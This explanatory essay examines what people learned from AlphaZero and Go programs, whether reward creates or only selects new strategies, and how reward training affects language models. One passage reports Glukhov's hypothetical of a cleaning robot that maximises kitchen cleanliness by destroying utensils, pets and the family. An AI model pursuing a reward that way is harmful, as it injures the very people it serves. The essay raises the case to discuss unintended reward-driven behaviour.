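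The remaining concepts were quick to learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student chose the teacher's move about as often as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

In that comparison, students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good training for chess in general, so part of the improvement on a concept may have had little to do with that concept.

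The novelty filter went back to the directions from the first stage. For each remaining concept, the researchers tried to rebuild its list of weights by combining a fixed number of directions from human games, and then the same number from AlphaZero's games:

novelty score = (error using human games) - (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 1 candidate in 57 passed both filters.

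Here, a concept is "novel" if patterns from the AlphaZero network's own games describe it better than patterns from a sample of grandmasters' games. A human player may still have had the idea before. The researchers fixed this criterion before any human judged the moves, which is an advantage over calling a move new because it startled the commentators.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

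Schut and colleagues give an example from early in a game. A grandmaster playing White chose a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop off, and it retreats to e3. This is the position the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six in the usual count, and keeps bringing out its other pieces. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn move.

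Players have long known how to provoke a weakening pawn move and that a queen sacrifice can work, but the grandmaster missed that provoking the pawn move made the sacrifice possible in this position. In another puzzle from the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's plan of a pawn break in front of its own king "not natural".

The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles from a single concept have in common. They describe this concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, often to improve piece placement, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between sides of the board.

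### Four grandmasters before and after

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles took part in the final test. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In phase 1, they solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, without explanations or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

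| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Before studying, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles, even with plenty of time, and the first grandmaster found none.

All four players improved, but the evidence that they learned the concepts is thin. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard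 error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain fewer than three standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published figure suggests.

Schut and colleagues' October 2023 preprint gave the scores as percentages. The March 2025 journal version also gives the numbers of puzzles, which makes the size of the experiment much easier to judge. It still lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, although the scores of 6 out of 16 and 7 out of 15 differ by 9 points.

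The study describes no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The second set may have been easier by chance, since randomly splitting eight puzzles can produce unequal halves. The grandmasters may also have picked up a general hint from phase 2 that the answer was rarely the natural move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. Even with so few players, they could have included a control by showing each grandmaster the solutions for one concept and then testing him or her on another, much as they had done with the computer students.

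The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them and could say what was good about them. They called the ideas "clever", "very nice" and hard to spot. But they saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so their success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not learn.

### What professional Go players took up

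Go professionals have been studying programs' moves since 2016, though not as part of an experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by analysing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*.

Shin and colleagues judged the quality of each move using a Go program stronger than any human. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program's choice led to a 52% chance of winning and the player's move to 49%, the player had given up three percentage points. The program generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 for every move in the data. The researchers judged novelty by checking whether the move had occurred before in the recorded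 history of the game.

Professional Go players made better decisions after programs had overtaken them, and Shin and colleagues found that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. Novelty alone doesn't show better play, because a new move can be a blunder. But according to Scientific American, after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, new moves contributed more to the quality of play than known moves did.

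The study uses a strong program to score professionals' moves, and professionals now train with such programs. A player who copied a program's choices would therefore score better even where those choices made no difference to the result. Part of the measured gain could be growing agreement with programs, although no better judge is available for most opening positions. The dates are also only circumstantial evidence that AI caused the gain, and the researchers say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

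Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved by memorising sequences that programs often play. They concluded that memorisation could not account for all of the improvement and probably did not cause the rise in new moves. That makes sense because a memorised sequence is new to the record only the first time someone plays it, so a player who keeps producing good new moves has to be finding them at the board or in preparation. Perhaps professionals absorbed some of the programs' judgement, such as how much territory a wall facing the centre is worth, and applied it in positions they had never studied with the programs.

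Professional openings could have become more alike over the same years. Shin and colleagues compare each move with past games, so a move can count as new even if a dozen other professionals adopt it in the same month. Games could also follow the same popular moves for longer and still contain more novelties afterwards. Researchers could test for convergence by applying the entropy measure from the AlphaZero study to professional openings year by year. A steady fall in entropy after 2016 would mean that players had converged.

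There is some reason to expect professional play to converge, since professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion even though DeepMind's tool rated it almost level with a quieter move. The four AlphaZero runs suggest a further danger that, if most professionals study with the same program, they may all adopt a preference that another training run would have reversed.

### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

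In his July 2026 handicap match against KataGo, which he won two games to one, Shin Jinseo used a corner sequence he had learned from AI.

KataGo almost certainly anticipated a sequence like that. A human player can use it without working out every variation or falling behind in the corner, because stronger programs have already checked it. The match doesn't show how much the sequence contributed to his win, and three games are too few to give a good estimate of the gap between the two players. Someone with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about one time in five.

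A person can learn such a sequence and use it against a program, which is some evidence of what was new in it. Grandmasters could not explain long stretches of the winning play in Ken Thompson's chess tablebases. But once players have seen the corner sequences, the early 3-3 invasion and the queen sacrifice that needs a pawn on h6, they can explain them in terms they already had. For these ideas, people lacked a correct judgement of when a known kind of move was worth playing, and they could learn that judgement from a program in a few years.

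This conclusion covers only the ideas that people adopted, which are bound to be the ones that suit human memory and reasoning. KataGo's strength also depends on thousands of accurate small judgements in every game, and on a search that corrects them. Ten years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, one of the best players in the world, who could study with programs every day, still took a two-stone handicap.

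## Does reward create or only select?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned when certain unfamiliar moves were worth playing, largely from the results of games. People who agree on this still disagree about whether reward created the new strategies or only selected them, mostly because they count different things as already present before training.

### What *Reward is enough* claims

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that success in a rich environment requires perception, memory, planning and many other abilities, so any behaviour that maximises reward there must include them. They argue that this is true even when the reward is trivial. An agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, for example, might have to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They also conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and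 error in such an environment will acquire these abilities in practice.

A Go program cannot beat strong players unless it opens sensibly, keeps its groups alive and judges what a wall is worth. That would be true even if no program had ever beaten them. The claim that reward creates these abilities depends on the conjecture about learning, and here Silver and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They expect the outcome to depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in biases, and they accept that someone could construct an environment in which learning fails. They also leave open how to build the agent, which for Go turned out to combine a network, a tree search and self-play.

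Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks that the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence is circular. If intelligence means achieving goals, and achieving goals means maximising reward, then the claim explains nothing. He compares it to the character in Molière who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

This complaint is fair against the general hypothesis but weaker against the Go example. Players had described ladders, joseki and the balance between territory and influence long before AlphaZero, without mentioning reward, so it was an open question whether a program trained on results would acquire these skills. KataGo, for instance, did not learn from years of reward for winning that a large ring of stones can be captured.

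### The rules, the list of moves and the search

Roitblat's other objection is that AlphaZero's designers had already solved much of the problem themselves. He borrows the point from Lachter and Bever, who in 1988 criticised a neural network that had learned English past tenses. They showed that its programmers had represented the sounds of words in a way that already contained the information the network needed. Roitblat sees the same problem in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's animal experiments. Skinner's rats learned to press a lever in a box where there was little else to do, and pigeons turned out to peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward. In each case, he argues, the researchers credited learning with something they had supplied themselves.

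People supplied AlphaZero's possible actions, among other things. For chess, the preprint by Silver and colleagues defines these as all the legal destinations of a player's pieces. Roitblat argues that reward can only raise the probability of actions that are already available, and since people made these actions available, reward created nothing.

*Reward is enough* gives a partial answer. It defines the environment as everything outside the part of the system that makes decisions, which includes the list of possible actions. The hypothesis was always about reward in an environment, and human players also get the legal moves from the rules. This answer doesn't cover the tree search or the network design, which belong to the agent.

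Comparing AlphaZero before and after training gives a better answer. The untrained program already had the rules, the list of moves and the search procedure, yet it played almost at random. Training changed only the weights, and everything it added to them about good play came from game results and from searches informed by those results. The built-in structure explains how AlphaZero was able to learn chess, but not why the program traps a queen in the corner after training and not before.

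Roitblat's argument also depends on what "available" means. Suppose a plan takes ten moves, and the policy gives each of them a probability of 10% when its turn comes. If we ignore the opponent's replies, the whole plan has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Even if all 44 million of AlphaZero's chess training games reached the position where the plan begins, the odds against the plan appearing even once would be more than 200 to 1. If training raises the probability of each move to 80%, the plan appears in about one in nine games that reach that position. The policy could choose any of the ten moves from the beginning, but the plan was available only in the sense that every possible game of chess is available, and by that standard no human player has ever invented a plan either.

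So the selection claim is true of single moves, but either false or trivial when extended to long plans. Roitblat makes a stronger point when he warns against explaining every feature of behaviour by its reward. He cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who compared some features of organisms to the spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The architect chose the arches, which created the spaces as a by-product, and someone later decorated the spaces.

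Reward alone did not determine every feature of AlphaZero's play. In four training runs with the same reward, two networks settled on the Berlin defence and two did not. Reward can explain why the networks avoided losing replies, but not why a particular network chose the Berlin. Some of the habits that surprised experts may also have been accidents of a single run. AlphaGo also played slack moves when ahead, which its reward merely did not discourage.

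### Strengthening what already happened

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on AI alignment researcher Alex Turner's site TurnTrout, describes a mechanism that seems to support the selection claim. Turner treats reward as something that updates a network rather than as a goal the network pursues. In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain works out which thoughts led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. If reward can strengthen only thoughts that have already occurred, something else has to produce each new thought first.

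Turner first described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he edited the essay to add that reward is not generally limited to reinforcing existing computations. In his view, it makes some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation, and so shapes the network. He even calls reward "the creator of new lines of cognition entirely", such as the thought that one shouldn't buy pizza when nearly full.

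He still holds a weaker version of the idea, that a network most easily learns things similar to what it already computes. A person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. In the earlier example of the two shoulder hits, reward for a familiar move likewise raised the odds of a similar move that the program had never played, producing a new behaviour mostly from existing parts.

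Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without search, so it fits AlphaGo's reward-trained policy better than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from searches, which often preferred a move that the network alone would not have played. Being able to strengthen only what has already happened therefore limits training much less when the training includes search.

### Small changes that add up

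Someone who thinks reward creates new behaviour can accept that every update starts from something the program already does. Each update starts where the last one ended, so a long series of them can reach behaviour that no single update could. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, finds the same idea in Skinner, who held that behaviour too complex to appear all at once can be "shaped through successive approximation". The trainer rewards a series of steps, each a little closer to the final behaviour.

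In the earlier example of the ring attack, five moves with a 0.6% chance each would occur together only about once in 130 billion attempts. A program that could keep each move once it had found it would need about 170 attempts per move, or about 830 in total.

But the program can keep a move only if it improves results before the other moves are in place. Pushing a rook's pawn one step often helps a little by itself. The moves of the ring attack gain nothing until the ring is almost closed, and KataGo's self-play missed the attack for years. The program that discovered the attack had the same reward for winning, but researchers trained it against progressively stronger opponents. AlphaZero likewise learned to solve more of the hard chess puzzles when some of its training games began partway through the solutions.

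In those experiments, people arranged the steps, as Skinner did. In ordinary self-play, an opponent that keeps improving supplies some of the steps, and nobody supplies the rest. Accumulation is therefore a good reply to the claim that reward only selects, but only for strategies that the program can reach through a series of improvements.

Glukhov, who rejects DeepMind's hypothesis, thinks accumulation can never amount to invention. He compares two ways of protecting a message from errors. A sender can repeat the message several times, and a gradual process could find the best number of repeats. The sender can instead use a block code, which adds a short summary that lets the receiver repair many errors and requires much less extra data than repetition. Glukhov says nobody can imagine optimisation arriving at block codes, because they differ from repetition in kind. He offers no experiment,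 and what people can imagine is weak evidence about what a search can find.

However, Glukhov also warns about reward without constraints, giving the example of a robot that maximises the cleanliness of a kitchen and might destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, since they all make a mess. Nobody would have built that behaviour into the robot or asked for it, so his warning holds only if maximising a reward can produce something the designers never supplied.

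A forum post, *Is true Novelty a Mirage?*, uses AlphaGo to argue against the view that everything new is old work mixed with some randomness. It argues that if this were true, every art form would be a noisy copy of cave painting. AlphaGo starts from a guess about good play, perhaps an imitated one, then plays it out, drops what did badly, strengthens what did well and repeats. Roitblat would call this process selection and the post calls it true novelty, though they could still agree on every step of how it works.

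### The comparison with natural selection

Roitblat's view of reward is much like the botanist Hugo de Vries's view of natural selection. Early in the twentieth century, de Vries complained that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but cannot explain their arrival.

Writing about human thought in 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge needs a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the ones selected. He called the variations "blind" because the thinker can't know in advance which will succeed. He accepted that people use shortcuts, such as trying out an action in imagination first, rather than guessing at random. But he held that the shortcuts themselves came from earlier blind variation and selection, and that going beyond them takes blind variation again.

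AlphaGo Zero fits Campbell's account fairly well. The noise it adds to the priors is blind because the random numbers don't depend on the board position. Game results select among the variations through the value estimates, and the network's weights retain what worked. The priors are a shortcut it learned in earlier rounds of the same process. On Campbell's account, it makes little sense to ask whether the variation or the selection was creative, because the process needs variation to supply candidates, and selection and retention to build on them.

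Philosophers of biology later disagreed about whether selection can explain the origin of a trait or only its spread. Elliott Sober compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room is full of readers, but not why any particular child can read. Karen Neander replied that selection also affects which variations arise next.

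To illustrate her point, suppose a trait needs two mutations, A and then B, and each arises once in a million births. In a population with a million births per generation and a single carrier of A, the chance that anyone in the next generation will have both is about one in a million. If A is useful and spreads to everyone, about one newborn per generation will have both. Selection has made the combination a million times more likely to arise, without causing either mutation.

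Sober's classroom is a good model of one policy-gradient update to a lookup table, which only changes the probabilities of existing moves. Neander's argument fits a whole training run better, because the results of earlier games determine which positions the program reaches and which replies it predicts, and these affect which moves it searches next.

In one respect network training is more creative than evolution. A mutation happens whether or not it would help, but training moves a network's weights in a direction that depends on who won the game. Reward therefore helps to create each new set of weights as well as to select among them. Silver and colleagues allow for this difference in *Reward is enough*, which treats reproductive success as one possible reward and notes that an artificial agent can maximise its own reward by methods other than mutation and crossover.

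Glukhov doubts that evolution maximises anything. He describes it as undirected exploration in which most variation makes no difference to fitness and selection mainly removes harmful variants. If he is right, evolution is weak evidence that reward drives the growth of intelligence. His argument would not apply to AlphaZero, because engineers chose its reward and designed the training to increase it.

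### Did the search supply the new moves?

Some people who doubt that reward creates new strategies attribute them to search. AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a very low probability, but the search chose it. Ken Thompson's tablebases found winning play that grandmasters could not explain, without any learning. On this view, search produces the new strategies, and reward only helps a network retain them.

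Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, in effect credits both reward and search, because he treats search as a procedure for finding out which moves lead to reward. A search compares moves by the values it passes back up the tree, and those values derive from the results of games. If a program could follow every line to the end, it would need only the rule for scoring a finished game. No program can do that in Go, so the value network substitutes for the part of the tree the search can't reach. Branwen calls the network a cache, meaning a store of answers that saves a computer from repeating a calculation.

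The selection rule supports his view. Suppose the value network gave every position the same value and the search never reached the end of a game. The search would then spread its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so move 37 would get about one visit in 10,000 however long the search ran. The search can explore an unlikely move, but it needs information about results to prefer that move. Building a tablebase also requires this information, since the program starts from checkmate and works backwards.

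A value network does more than an ordinary cache, which only returns answers the computer has already worked out for the same question. The network also evaluates positions that no program has ever searched, by generalising from others. This makes it far more useful than a cache, but less reliable. The ring attack, for example, exposed an error in KataGo's network that even very long searches could not correct.

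### Does AlphaZero aim at reward?

Branwen made the cache argument in a dispute with Turner about a different question, whether AlphaZero is trying to get reward. Turner thinks it isn't, because training a network to evaluate positions and then searching with it does not make the whole system pursue the reward signal itself. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would accept Branwen's description if a program got most of its power from searching directly for reward. According to a footnote in Turner's essay, the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search at the time of play.

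Branwen replies that a long enough search corrects the network's errors and converges on whatever earns the most reward, even if that were losing. As evidence, he points to Go and chess programs that give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make the win safer, as they should if the reward ignores the margin of victory.

That evidence can't settle the matter, because in these games winning and getting the reward are the same thing. An experiment could separate the two by taking a trained AlphaZero, leaving its network alone and changing the scoring rule in its search so that a loss counted as +1. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches many finished positions, the program should start playing to lose. In the opening, where almost all its values come from the network, it should keep playing to win. Turner would be right about the opening and Branwen about the endgame, and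 a longer search would make the switch happen earlier in the game. Branwen's argument holds completely only if the search covers the whole game, which is impossible in practice.

Whether a program pursues reward doesn't determine where its new moves come from. A program that pursues only reward might still just choose from a fixed set of plans, and training might produce a new plan in a program that has no goal.

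### Why the credit has no percentages

One could ask how much of a new strategy came from reward and how much from search. Suppose researchers measured how often four versions of a program find a good but unfamiliar move. Two versions learned from the real results of their games, and two learned from shuffled results, which are unrelated to how well anyone played. The figures here are invented.

| | Trained on real results | Trained on shuffled results |
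|---|---|---|
| With search | 80% | 0% |
| Without search | 0% | 0% |

The full program loses 80 percentage points without the search, and also loses 80 without the real results. If each part gets credit for the loss from removing it, the two get 160 points of credit in total for an effect of 80. Giving them 40 points each would provide no information about search or reward, because any two indispensable parts would get the same even split.

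Lewontin made this argument in 1974 about heredity and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed, but no such count is possible if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Sober later made a similar distinction between causes whose effects add up and causes that depend on each other. Dividing the credit would make sense if the four versions had scored 10% with neither part, 30% with search alone, 60% with real results alone and 80% with both, because search would then add 20 points and real results 50, whichever was added first.

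Real programs probably fall between these two cases. QZero reached a strong amateur level without any search, so reward can do a good deal by itself. Without its search, AlphaGo Zero still plays well but has almost no chance against the full program.

Lewontin also showed that a cause's share depends on which cases someone compares. If every program in a group searches, but half trained on real results and half on shuffled ones, then in the first table training accounts for every difference in which programs find the move. If they all trained on real results but only half search, search accounts for every difference, even though the move and the way each part works are the same.

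This may be why informed people explain AlphaGo so differently. Pachi and other earlier Go programs already used tree search, so people who compare AlphaGo with them are right to credit its trained networks. Those who compare it with its own raw network are also right to credit the search.

### Reward training in language models

Researchers now have the same argument about language models. Companies first train a base model to predict text, then often reward it for correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compare these conditions with those in Go. A model that writes word by word has vastly more options than a Go player, so it can't begin from random play and has to rely on what it learned from text. Answers that stray far from that text are mostly nonsense and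 get no reward. The model also answers once and is scored once, rather than playing out a game against an opponent that improves alongside it. Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from the base model, and *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a strong penalty limits training to changing the probabilities of answers the model could already reach. Novelty is also harder to establish than it was for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, because a skill that shows up after reward training may have been present but rare in the base model, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes.

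Yue and colleagues counted the problems that a model solves at least once in many tries. One base model solved 9.9% of its training problems on a single try and 67.2% within 256 tries. After 450 steps of reward training, it solved 42.5% and 64.3%, so it was much more reliable but covered slightly fewer problems. Training a model on a stronger model's worked answers did widen the range of problems it could solve. *The Invisible Leash* reports a similar pattern with thousands of tries per question: a model with unusually long reward training solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both results depend on how many tries are allowed, since the base model gives every possible answer some tiny probability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model needed at most 64 tries to solve all 29 problems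 that reward training had apparently fixed.

In other experiments, reward training did extend what a model could do. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had failed 128 times on each of a family of programming puzzles solved them all after reward training in stages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve problems it had failed in all of 256 tries, although it increasingly lost the ability to solve others as training continued. Much seems to depend on whether the model can already do the parts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training taught a model to solve chains of three to five sub-problems, but only if it had first seen worked examples of chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve each sub-problem alone, but the paper acknowledges that another team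 found otherwise. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, concludes that the answer depends on whether the base model sometimes produces a full solution and, if it doesn't, whether it has the component skills. AlphaGo Zero began with neither but could still learn, because even a game between two random players has a winner.
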